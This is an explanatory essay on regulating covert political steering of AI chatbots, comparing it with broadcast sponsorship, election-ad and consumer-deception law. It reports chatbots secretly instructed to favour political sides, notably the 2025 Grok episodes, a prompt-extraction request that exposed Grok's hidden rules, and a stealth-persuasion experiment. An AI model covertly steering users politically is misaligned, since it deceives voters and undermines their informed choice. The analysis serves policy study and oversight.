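# Should hidden political steering of AI chatbots be regulated like undisclosed political advertising?

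## What covert political steering is and how it is done

Covert political steering means deliberately making an AI chatbot favour a political side, cause or candidate without telling its users. The company behind a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, shapes its answers by deciding what the underlying model learns, which standing instructions it receives and which websites it searches. Any of these decisions can serve a political aim, and users see only the answers.

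American law already deals with part of a similar, long-standing problem in broadcasting and election campaigns. A station that takes money to air something must tell its audience who paid (sponsorship identification), and many political advertisements must carry a disclaimer naming who paid for them. Whether chatbots need a comparable rule became a concrete question in 2025, when users twice caught Grok following political instructions that xAI had not announced. The question became more pressing in 2026, when some American voters began asking chatbots about their ballots. The New Republic, drawing on a New York Times report from July, described a California Democrat who faced 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded the ballot to Claude, asked which candidates fitted his values and finished in half an hour.

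### The definition and its limits

A chatbot is steered only if somebody with control over it meant its answers to tilt. This excludes the unintended lean that researchers often measure. In a May 2025 study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, over 10,000 Americans judged how chatbots handled political questions, and even the Democratic raters saw a leftward tilt in almost all the leading models. Meta, which makes the Llama models, has blamed training data for the lean. A measured lean is poor evidence for or against intent. As The New Republic points out, the same raters placed xAI's models second furthest to the left among the eight companies in the study, although xAI has the best-documented history of pushing its chatbot towards its owner's politics.

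Unintended errors do not count as covert steering. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties. A voter could not have told whether this was error or deliberate favouritism. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, treats this as a failure to match voters' opinions to parties, and distinguishes it from the possibility that a chatbot's owner decides to promote certain parties.

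What counts as political is harder to define. The definition covers causes as well as candidates, so a hidden push for a policy such as universal basic income (a regular cash payment from the government to everyone) qualifies even when no election is near, while one for the company's own phone plan does not. Instructions that fall between these will always be disputed. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution told NPR that some people regard basic scientific facts as left-leaning. If a company quietly instructs its chatbot to follow the scientific consensus on climate change, users will disagree about whether that is accuracy or steering.

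Steering must also be undisclosed to the user to count as covert. This excludes a one-sided essay written for a user who asked for the best case for a tax cut, and a campaign chatbot that announces its party at the top of the screen. Cases are harder to classify when the company discloses some information, but not necessarily where users will see it. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions so that it would assume viewpoints from the media were biased. By then xAI had begun posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A file there is enough to inform reporters and engineers, but it probably doesn't inform the person typing a question into X.

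### Where steering can enter

The simplest place to steer a chatbot is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives it before the user's first message. The model treats these instructions as guidance for the whole conversation. Someone at the company can add a line in plain English, and every new conversation will start from the altered text. Deleting the line undoes the change just as quickly. The company's engineers control the system prompt, or, if another business has rented the model to build its own chatbot, that business does.

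A system prompt can instruct a chatbot to steer users subtly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For some participants, the system prompt instructed the chatbot to argue against their existing view on universal basic income. It was told to do this in passing, at most once in a relevant session, and only when the conversation turned to subjects like personal finances, welfare or the economic effects of AI. A second model judged whether each insertion sounded natural. If it classified an insertion in a reply's closing paragraph as forced, the software cut that paragraph before the participant saw it. The measured effect on opinion was very small.

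A prompt is text, so the company can keep every version, with dates and the names of the people who edited it. Users can also sometimes get the model to print its instructions, but this evidence needs some care because the printed version can be inaccurate.

Steering through post-training leaves far less evidence. At this later stage of training, the company shows the model examples of good answers, or has people or other models score rival answers to the same question, and then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring guidelines favour answers sympathetic to one party, the model becomes more sympathetic to that party. Companies already use training to shape their models' political behaviour, and some say so. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic trains Claude for "political even-handedness", meaning it should treat competing viewpoints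 with equal depth and engagement. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a political lean "comparable to Grok". The methods used to move a model towards the political centre would also work to make it favour one side.

Only those who train the model, or pay for further training, can steer it through training. This leaves no written instruction to find, because the preference is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Outsiders may be able to establish a lean by asking the chatbot hundreds of paired questions and comparing the answers. Proof that somebody intended the lean would have to come from inside the company, in scoring guidelines, training examples or messages between staff.

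A third way to steer a chatbot is through the web searches it runs before answering, which have become more common. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported that the company's models ran a web search on 92 to 95 percent of questions about the midterms. The model writes a query, a search system returns pages, software ranks or filters them, and the model composes an answer from what remains. Someone can introduce a political tilt at any of these steps. An engineer might block certain outlets, rank others higher, or instruct the model to consult one person's opinions first. Something close to the last happened in July 2025, when TechCrunch found the newly launched Grok 4 searching Elon Musk's posts before it answered controversial questions. Its reasoning log included the line "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration".

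The company and its search provider control this route, though outsiders can also plant pages on the web for chatbots to find. Users can check the sources an answer cites, and in Grok's case they could read the search itself, but they can't tell from the answer whether a filter removed a page.

Covert steering can also be paid for. OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and Erikson warns that chatbots could later suggest sponsored political content inside answers, or let campaigns vary their message from one narrow group of voters to the next. A labelled advertisement beside an answer is ordinary advertising, but it becomes covert steering when the payment changes the answer and nobody tells the user. Erikson is describing a risk, and there is no known political case. The company and its customer would control the steering jointly, and their deal would produce records that investigators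 know how to read, such as contracts and invoices. Existing sponsorship rules also fit paid placement better than other kinds of steering, because they usually depend on consideration, meaning money or anything else of value that one party gives another in exchange, which is absent when an owner tilts a chatbot out of conviction.

### The Grok episodes of 2025

The main documented cases come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, replies to users in public on X, the social network Musk also owns.

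In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, an X user asked the chatbot who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was and told it to print all the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, its list included rules the user had not supplied, one of which read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." A user who goes by "Wyatt Walls" spread the discovery by posting screenshots on 23 February. The user added, in a note the Latin Times reproduced, that the line was in the part of the prompt governing search results. The episode therefore combined two of the routes above, since it involved a written instruction that worked by removing sources.

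Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed the instruction. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that Musk had played no part. The company reversed the change once users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said that xAI leaves its prompts open for users to inspect and that "the system is working as it should".

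The second episode began on 14 May 2025. For several hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of a campaign of extermination, in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles' shortstop. Grok supplied them, then immediately began discussing attacks on white farmers. This time the strange answers revealed the change. When one user asked why Grok kept raising the topic, it replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address it, according to SpaceDaily.

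xAI's statement dated the change to about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, and called it an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account that answers on X. The change, in the company's words, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement did not quote the instruction itself, so less is public about the wording in May than in February. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that somebody had got around its review process for prompt changes. It promised tighter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of the prompts. It did not disclose what had happened to the staff responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

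Both episodes were political, and xAI did not tell users about either change before they noticed it. Intent is less clear. Someone wrote each instruction on purpose, which satisfies the definition, but xAI says individual employees acted without permission, and the only source for that is the company itself. The February episode is also an imperfect example of secrecy, because anyone who asked could see the prompt.

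The clumsiness of both attempts matters more for the argument over regulation. A single request exposed one, and a question about baseball exposed the other. Cases discovered this way will mostly be crude edits to system prompts. We can learn little from them about how often companies tilt their models through post-training, which need not produce either giveaway. The absence of known cases at other companies is therefore only weak evidence that those companies aren't steering their models.

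No comparable case from 2026 appears to have come to light. A July 2026 New Republic essay hostile to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke" AI called xAI "the one company with a documented record" of such conduct, and the most recent Grok incident it listed was from July 2025. The best-documented covert steering of 2026 is the academic experiment by Velez and colleagues, who built a chatbot for the purpose.

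### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The most detailed figures concern Claude and come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (14 October 2026). For this post, the company analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined. Elections or voting accounted for 0.51 percent, and requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent.

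Those shares rose steeply as the vote approached. On Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 percent of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting, roughly ten times the October share. Most people still wanted information, but for judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters often have little other information about such contests, so a tilted answer would compete with fewer other sources there than in a race for governor.

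Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analyzed Anthropic's public data for April and May and found that about half a percent of American conversations were about politics, with only 3 percent of those ending in advice or a recommendation. The half-percent figure is much lower than Anthropic's October count of 5.75 percent, at least partly because the public data classify each conversation by its main topic, while the October count included any conversation that touched on politics or social issues.

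*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. That is around 20 million people, although Pew's headline presents the share as small. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October. About half of adults use chatbots for some purpose. Erikson cites polling from before the British local elections of May 2026, which found that nearly 5 percent of voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote and one in seven were open to it.

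Steering can reach further than these figures indicate, since the baseball podcast's question was not about politics. But the figures suggest that steering that occurred only in answers to sincere political questions would reach most of its audience in the last weeks before an election.

### Four proposed responses

Some would extend the advertising rules to require chatbot companies to tell users when a political interest has influenced the answers, and to name that interest. Others would treat hidden steering as consumer deception, as the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, proposed in July 2026 for companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". A third group would require companies to publish their chatbots' instructions and let independent auditors test the answers, whether or not anyone has paid to influence them. Opponents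 of all these mandates would keep government out, because an official with the power to punish hidden bias must first decide what an unbiased answer is.

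## The case for extending sponsorship and political-ad disclosure rules to chatbots

The case for applying the advertising rules to chatbots rests on a principle that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stated in 1961: "the public is entitled to know by whom it is persuaded." American, European and British law all apply this principle, but some rules require disclosure based on payment, and others based on who is speaking or what the speaker is trying to achieve. A chatbot would meet most of these tests if a campaign had paid to steer it, but few if its owner steered it out of conviction.

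### Sponsorship identification in American broadcasting

Congress borrowed the broadcasting disclosure rule from postal law. Kielbowicz and Lawson (2004), in *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting*, trace it to the Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912. Magazines then received heavily subsidised postage, and some publishers used it to circulate advertisements disguised as articles. The Act required them to label such material "advertisement". In 1913 the Supreme Court upheld the requirement as a condition of the subsidised rate, because a publisher who refused to comply could still use the mail at the ordinary price.

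Section 19 of the Radio Act of 1927 applied the same idea to stations, which profited from the public airwaves much as publishers had profited from public postage. A station that received "service, money, or any other valuable consideration" for airing something had to announce who had paid for it or supplied it when it aired. Representative Emanuel Celler tried unsuccessfully to make stations use the blunter word "advertising". The Communications Act of 1934 kept the rule almost word for word as Section 317.

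For nearly twenty years regulators hardly used the sponsorship disclosure requirement. Commercial sponsors wanted credit and put their names in programme titles, but people promoting ideas had more reason to hide. In the early 1940s some stations carried *Businessmen Look to the Future* without mentioning that it came from the National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby. Listeners to other programmes heard only that a "Citizens Committee" or "Civic League" had provided them. During the 1944 presidential campaign, some stations ran recorded party spots and called them "political announcements". That December the FCC issued its first detailed sponsorship rules, which applied mainly to politics and public affairs. Anyone who wants to use these rules against hidden political persuasion can fairly point out that they were first developed in detail for that purpose.

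The 1944 rules also covered political material that a station received free. If a lobby gave a station a finished programme, the FCC treated the gift as something of value because it saved the station the cost of making one. In 1958 the FCC applied the rule to NAM's coverage of a strike at the Kohler plumbing company. NAM had paid a Washington television station to prepare hour-long daily summaries of Senate hearings on the dispute. It offered the films to other stations for $475, but none bought them, so it gave them away. The accompanying script credited the Washington station and did not mention NAM. One broadcaster, which had used clips in its newscasts, argued that they were no different from library pictures. The FCC disagreed, because the free supply had induced the station to use them. It also faulted stations in North Dakota that had picked up the film by relay and never dealt with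 NAM.

The present law came out of the 1959 and 1960 scandal over payola, or secret payment for airtime. Congressional investigators heard that record promoters gave disc jockeys cash to play particular songs, and discovered that a department store had paid $10,000 to get an employee onto the quiz show *The $64,000 Question*, where he was to mention the store. Station managers protested that they did not always know what their staff had accepted, and that outside companies made much of what they aired. A disclosure duty that fell only on stations would therefore miss payments the stations did not know about.

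The U.S. Congress dealt with this in its *Communications Act Amendments, 1960* (1960) by requiring the people involved in a payment to report it up the chain of production. If a record company pays a station's music director to play a song, both must tell the station before the broadcast. If the money goes to an outside producer instead, the producer and the payer must report it to the producer's employer, to whoever commissioned the programme or to the station. Anyone who then supplies the programme to someone else must pass on what they know about the payment. Once the station receives the report, it must announce the payment as if it had taken the money itself. Paying for airplay is therefore legal if the station tells listeners, but concealing the payment is a crime, which the FCC lists as punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

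Section 317, titled *Announcement of payment for broadcast* in the U.S. Code, requires stations to use "reasonable diligence" to get the information from their employees and the people they deal with directly, rather than simply wait for these reports.

Congress narrowed the rule at the same time. In March 1960 the FCC had declared that stations would have to announce free records and props, and broadcasters complained that they would have to interrupt their music to credit every disc. The amended section exempts goods and services supplied free or cheaply for use on air, unless the supplier gets more promotion than the programme reasonably needs. If a game show gives away a donated refrigerator, the station doesn't have to disclose the donation when the host only describes the refrigerator, but it does when the host urges viewers to buy one.

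The rules are stricter for political programmes and discussions of controversial issues. For these, Section 317 lets the FCC require an announcement whenever somebody has supplied films, scripts, talent or other help "as an inducement to the broadcast". Under that power, the FCC's current rule, *Sponsorship identification; list retention; related requirements*, requires the station to disclose the help at both the beginning and the end of the broadcast, or once if it lasts five minutes or less. The station must give the sponsor's "true identity", which means naming the client if it knows or could reasonably find out that an agent is acting for one. When an organisation pays for or supplies political matter, the station must also keep a list of the organisation's senior officers or directors available to the public for two years.

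All these duties depend on somebody giving something of value in return for airtime. In May 1961 the FCC proposed that stations also disclose their own financial interest in whatever they promoted. It reasoned that an owner who controls a programme can insert a promotion without being bribed, and that the public was "no less entitled to know" about that motive. The industry ridiculed the plan. One law firm asked whether a station that aired a comedian's routine with a telephone would have to announce that its janitor had his life savings in AT&T shares. The FCC backed down. The abandoned proposal is the closest broadcasting came to a rule for a company that politically steers its own chatbot, but it covered only financial interests and would not have required owners to disclose their political convictions.

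### Disclaimers on American election advertising

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers a separate disclaimer requirement for political ads. It falls most heavily on political committees, which include campaigns, parties and other groups organised to influence federal elections. *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a committee to put a disclaimer on all its public advertising, on mass emails, and on any website or "internet application" it offers to the public. Other people and companies need a disclaimer only on advertisements that expressly call for a federal candidate's election or defeat, ask for contributions, or count as an "electioneering communication". An electioneering communication is a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that refers to a federal candidate shortly before an election.

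The wording of a disclaimer depends on who paid for the advertisement and whether the candidate approved it. The FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* gives the example "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee" for an advertisement paid for by a campaign. If an outside group paid, the disclaimer must name the group and state whether a candidate authorised the message. An unauthorised advertisement must also include the payer's address, telephone number or website. On radio and television, candidates must personally state that they approved their own advertisements.

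For most speakers, the disclaimer rule applies online only when a fee is paid. In 2022 the FEC widened its definition of public advertising to include communications "placed for a fee" on another person's website, digital device, app or advertising platform. The current text also covers paying such a platform to make a message more prominent. Readers must be able to see the disclaimer without clicking. If space is so limited that the full disclaimer would fill more than a quarter of the advertisement, a short version can name the payer and put the rest one click away.

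This focus on paid material reflects the FEC's view, when it wrote its main internet rules, that the internet warranted "a restrained regulatory approach" (Federal Register, 2006). Campaign-finance law also exempts news stories, commentaries and editorials, provided that no party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. This media exemption extends to online publications, and a chatbot company might try to claim it.

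Some political chatbots already fall under these rules. A campaign that offers voters a chatbot on its website or in its own app needs a disclaimer, because the regulation covers committees' websites and internet applications. A committee that buys an advertising slot beside a chatbot's answers needs one too. If a committee pays to change the answers themselves, the regulation's phrase "placed or promoted for a fee" arguably still applies, though it more naturally describes a separate advertisement than an altered answer.

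The disclaimer rules do not cover some other cases. An ordinary company could pay for a chatbot to covertly favour universal basic income, and it would owe no disclaimer as long as the answers mentioned no candidate and asked for no contributions. A chatbot's owner who told it to praise one party's candidates would also owe none, because the owner pays no fee and uses no one else's platform.

### European and British rules

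Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages that a political actor, such as a party or candidate, publishes or has someone else publish, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also covers a message from anyone else if it is both likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law. The messages are normally paid for, but the definition expressly includes "in-house activities", so an organisation can't avoid the rules by doing the work itself. This test is considerably broader than the American ones. The regulation excludes opinions expressed in a personal capacity, and editorial content unless a third party has specifically paid for it.

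Every political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as one, names the sponsor and, where applicable, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and identifies the election or legislation at issue. The label must also direct readers to a longer notice with details such as the amount spent and where the money came from. If a sponsor used personal data to decide who would see the advertisement, recipients must also be told the main parameters and logic of the selection, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) explain in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The largest platforms must keep the online political advertisements they carry in a public archive for seven years after last showing them.

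Rauchfleisch and Jungherr state that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. It was written for advertisements, but its definition covers messages published "by any means", so it could arguably cover a party's own campaigning chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot with a hidden political slant is harder to fit within the definition. Its owner would presumably call the answers editorial content or ordinary information, and a regulator would have to show that the company had designed them to influence a vote.

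Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure does not cover who is behind the answers or what they want. It would not have helped the people running the baseball podcast in May 2025, who already knew that Grok was an AI.

Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, is potentially much stronger. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. A secret instruction to favour one party might well count as deceptive. But the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would struggle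 to prove that a few slanted answers changed somebody's vote, let alone that the change significantly harmed anyone in particular.

The AI Act also classes as high-risk any system "intended to be used" to influence an election or how people vote, if people see its output directly. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and provide for human oversight. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the supplier's own instructions, marketing and technical documents. A company is unlikely to mention covert steering in these, so the category may miss it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

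British law requires disclosure on some unpaid political material, depending on who publishes it. Since November 2023, the Elections Act 2022 has required all paid digital political advertisements to carry an "imprint" giving the name and address of the promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter published them. Unpaid digital material needs one if it concerns an election or referendum and comes from a party, a candidate, an elected official or a registered campaigner. A free chatbot that a British party launched to win votes would probably need an imprint. A technology company that politically steered its own chatbot without being paid would not have to provide one unless it had registered as a campaigner.

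### Why supporters think chatbots need such rules more than broadcasters do

Sponsorship rules leave people free to say what they like. Kielbowicz and Lawson describe the labels as context that helps an audience evaluate a message, in a system that otherwise relies on the audience to sort good arguments from bad. Someone who hears that an employers' group paid for a talk on wages can discount the talk or look for the union's reply. If the station hides the employers' role, listeners are likely to trust the talk as much as they trust the station. In 1944 a lawyer for the broadcasters' trade association welcomed the FCC's new rules because they would stop political groups from cloaking propaganda "with the prestige of the particular station".

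A chatbot has similar prestige, and people extend it to every subject they ask about. The chatbot that suggests how to vote on a ballot measure may have fixed the same user's spreadsheet that morning. No change of voice or break in the conversation shows that an advertiser is influencing the answer. The user has usually asked the question, too, and supporters of disclosure can reasonably argue that people are less guarded about an answer they requested than about an advertisement that interrupts them.

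Broadcasts are also public, even when their sponsors are hidden. In 1943 the FCC's chairman, James Fly, described a sponsored news programme that was "peddling ideas to you from company headquarters", which he said only careful listening would reveal. Fly, union leaders and rival politicians could all hear such programmes because everyone received the same broadcast, and labour's complaints about them helped to produce the 1944 rules. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person, usually in private, so someone who receives a slanted answer has nothing to compare it with, and the people best placed to object never see it.

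In *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Lin argues that a chatbot is more like a canvasser than an advertisement because it responds to each voter individually. But most people who open the door to a canvasser know that the visitor wants their vote, while a chatbot can hide that purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the wrong lies in hiding it. They consider a disclosure useful when it tells people something they do not already know, and people generally know when they are talking to a chatbot. They therefore favour "intent disclosure", a notice stating that the chatbot is trying to persuade, which side it supports and what instructions it has been given. In their experiment, adding this notice to a label identifying the chatbot as AI cut the chatbot's persuasive effect roughly in half.

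A disclosure notice would have to describe a chatbot's instructions as well as name its owner, because ownership is a poor guide to what a chatbot has been told to do. Few Grok users can be unaware of Elon Musk's politics, so a notice that only named him might seem redundant. But knowing his views would not have revealed Grok's search instruction of February 2025.

### Lin's plan for Canada

Lin's brief is the most detailed proposal for bringing chatbots under election law. Canada requires parties and other campaigners to state in a tagline who authorised their election advertising, and large platforms must keep a public registry of these advertisements. Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, counts online material as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a "placement cost" (a charge for advertising space or access to an audience). A party can therefore put a persuasive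 chatbot on its own website and report it as a campaign expense without telling users who is behind it.

Lin would begin with changes that need no new legislation. Elections Canada could state that a campaign incurs a placement cost when it pays another website to host its chatbot, a platform to promote it, or an intermediary for each conversation delivered. The agency has already decided similarly on paid influencers, reasoning that the campaign is buying access to their audience. During the official campaign periods, such a chatbot would then need the usual tagline, and its entry points could appear in the platforms' registries.

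The brief suggests in passing that computing costs might also make a campaign's chatbot an advertisement, because the campaign pays a little for every message the chatbot generates. This is less convincing, because paying for computing power is closer to paying a campaign office's electricity bill than to buying an audience. If computing costs did make a chatbot an advertisement, hosting costs would presumably do the same for a party's own website, which Elections Canada does not treat as an advertisement.

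Spending would also become easier to track. Campaigns already have to report the cost of designing, developing and distributing online communications used during an election. Lin wants the reporting forms to list chatbots separately, with entries for development, service fees and moderation. If a campaign distributed its chatbot through paid channels, production costs would count towards the spending limit even if it had built the chatbot long before the election. Otherwise a party could develop the system early without reporting the cost, then deploy it widely once the campaign began.

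The remaining proposals would require Parliament to act. A chatbot promoting a party or candidate would have to display throughout the conversation that it is an AI and who is sponsoring it. Lin wants this requirement to apply all year, because Canada's tagline rules lapse between elections, when chatbots can still persuade people. Parliament could presume that any chatbot from a party, candidate or registered outside campaigner is partisan, including one built on a rented commercial model. News organisations, academic researchers and individual voters using chatbots non-commercially would be exempt.

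Lin also recognises that an ordinary advertising archive would not work, since a chatbot produces different text for every user. Sponsors would instead keep a written "instruction set" and give it to election officials on request. It would describe what the chatbot may promote or oppose, which claims and topics are off limits, and when it should pass a conversation to someone else. This is a sensible substitute, similar in purpose to the officers' list that American stations keep. But the instruction set records what a sponsor authorised, which may differ from what the chatbot tells voters, and the public would not automatically see it.

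The plan targets campaigners who deploy chatbots. It would cover a party that rented a model and instructed it to win votes, and probably a lobby group that paid for placement in someone else's chatbot. The February and May 2025 changes to Grok would fall outside its main provisions, because xAI was not a party, a candidate or a registered campaigner, and nobody is known to have paid it to make them. To cover such companies, the plan would have to apply regardless of payment or campaign status.

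### Other proposals

Erikson would extend advertising law by adding duties for platforms. Political advertisements would keep their taglines, and online platforms, including chatbots, would have to show users when and how someone had targeted an advertisement at them. The EU takes this approach, but the major online platforms stopped accepting political advertising there rather than comply. Erikson says governments that copy the rules should work with platforms on how to implement them. A chatbot company under similar pressure could refuse paid political content fairly easily. If the duty also covered ordinary answers, the company might refuse political questions altogether, and voters would lose help that some of them value. Brazilian voters lost such help in March 2026, when the country's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice, a step Erikson considers excessive.

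American legislators have concentrated on related problems. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced in March 2025, would ban materially deceptive AI-generated audio and images of federal candidates. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill of October 2025 mainly about protecting children, would make chatbots remind users at regular intervals that they are not human. Neither bill would require a company to disclose that it had instructed a chatbot to favour a party.

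A 2025 Utah law comes closer, although it is about commerce. If a mental-health chatbot promotes a product during a conversation, it must identify the promotion as an advertisement and disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement behind it. This is in effect a sponsorship-identification rule for one type of chatbot. Extending it from products to candidates and causes would not be difficult, but the rule would still depend on the company having an outside partner to disclose.

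### Matching the old rules to chatbots

The duty to report payments up the chain may be the most useful part of the payola reforms for chatbot law. The model's developer, a business that rents the model and a search provider can all shape one answer. A lobby could pay any of them, or one of their employees, without the others knowing. Under this duty, both the payer and the recipient would have to report the payment before the altered product reached the public, and the user-facing company would have to make reasonable enquiries and display the notice.

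The same duty would have done little about Grok. By xAI's own account, the company was roughly like a station manager whose disc jockey had misbehaved. But the disc jockey had taken money, and there is no evidence that anyone at xAI did. To cover Grok, a rule would have to require disclosure of the instruction itself, whether or not anyone had paid for it.

The table compares the parts of a sponsorship rule with their closest chatbot equivalents. The notice is the easiest part to adapt. The message is the hardest, because a regulator can replay a broadcast but cannot collect every private answer a chatbot gives.

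| Element | Under the existing rules | Chatbot counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | A person or group that gives money, services or free political material | A campaign or lobby that pays to influence answers | An owner acting from conviction has no outside payer |
| Carrier | A radio or television station, or a website that sells advertising space | The company whose chatbot the user is talking to | Model developers, businesses that rent models and search providers may share control |
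| Message | A programme or advertisement that others can also see | A slanted instruction, training preference or search filter, and the answers it produces | Answers vary from user to user, and slant from training may leave no written instruction |
| Audience notice | A broadcast announcement, or a "paid for by" line | An intent disclosure that stays visible during the conversation and names any sponsor | A notice is only as accurate as the company's account of its own aims |
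| Public record | A list of the sponsor's officers, or an archive of advertisements | Dated instructions, sponsorship contracts and a record of where the chatbot was in use | A record of instructions does not show what users were told |

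## The case for treating hidden steering as consumer deception

The advertising rules largely don't cover an owner who steers a chatbot out of conviction. Consumer-protection law might cover that owner, since it depends on what a company has led its customers to expect. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) released a nine-page draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that applies this idea to AI. The draft interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that a company probably deceives its users if it markets a chatbot as a source of good answers while secretly steering it towards some other objective.

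The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had approved the draft 2-0, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked for comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

The draft began as a response to state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to seek a national AI policy in place of differing state rules. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC took more than six months. The theory of hidden steering is the first half of the argument Trump had requested against certain state laws.

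### The Commission's argument

The FTC uses a three-part test for deception that it set out in 1983. First, a company must have made a representation, left something out or followed a practice that is likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably. Third, what the company did or left out must be material, meaning likely to affect what people do or decide about the product. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was misled, as the media-policy group Free Press (2026) noted in its comment.

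To apply the test to chatbots, the FTC starts with their marketing. It contends that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", to aim for the best output possible within their technical and financial limits. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC's evidence includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC adds that people buy these products to answer questions and solve problems, and now trust them on health, money and relationships. It concludes that users reasonably expect a chatbot to try to do what they asked. A company that secretly gives the chatbot a competing aim has probably deceived them.

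The draft's main example is a company that trains a model to correct what its developers regard as "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists other reasons for steering that the FTC considered, including public pressure over politically sensitive answers and a developer's own policy preferences.

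The FTC's theory does not cover honest error. Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods because of the technology's limits, and a company that promised only to try has not broken its promise if it tried and the chatbot still got something wrong. The company could still violate Section 5 by misrepresenting how often this happens. The theory would not cover the Dutch chatbots that over-recommended two parties in 2025 if they did so by accident.

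The FTC must therefore show that a company steered its chatbot on purpose, but the company's reason is irrelevant. Deception law protects customers' understanding of the product, and a good motive doesn't make them any less misled. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to January 2021, is one of the draft's most thorough critics, but he accepts this point as settled law. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he also supports the exemption for honest error.

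A company can avoid liability by telling users what it is doing. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, and that a one-time notice may also be inadequate if later marketing restores the original impression. The further the chatbot departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. If a chatbot quietly favoured one party whenever taxes came up, the company would probably have to display a notice during the conversation. The FTC gives little practical guidance on matters such as how often to repeat the notice or how to describe a model's training without overwhelming people.

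### How this differs from the advertising rules

Under the FTC's theory, the company's duty comes from its own promises, so it applies even if nobody paid for the steering and no candidate was involved. If xAI was already marketing Grok as "truth-seeking" in February 2025, the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from accusations of misinformation fits the theory well. xAI could still argue that an employee's unapproved edit was not the company's design choice.

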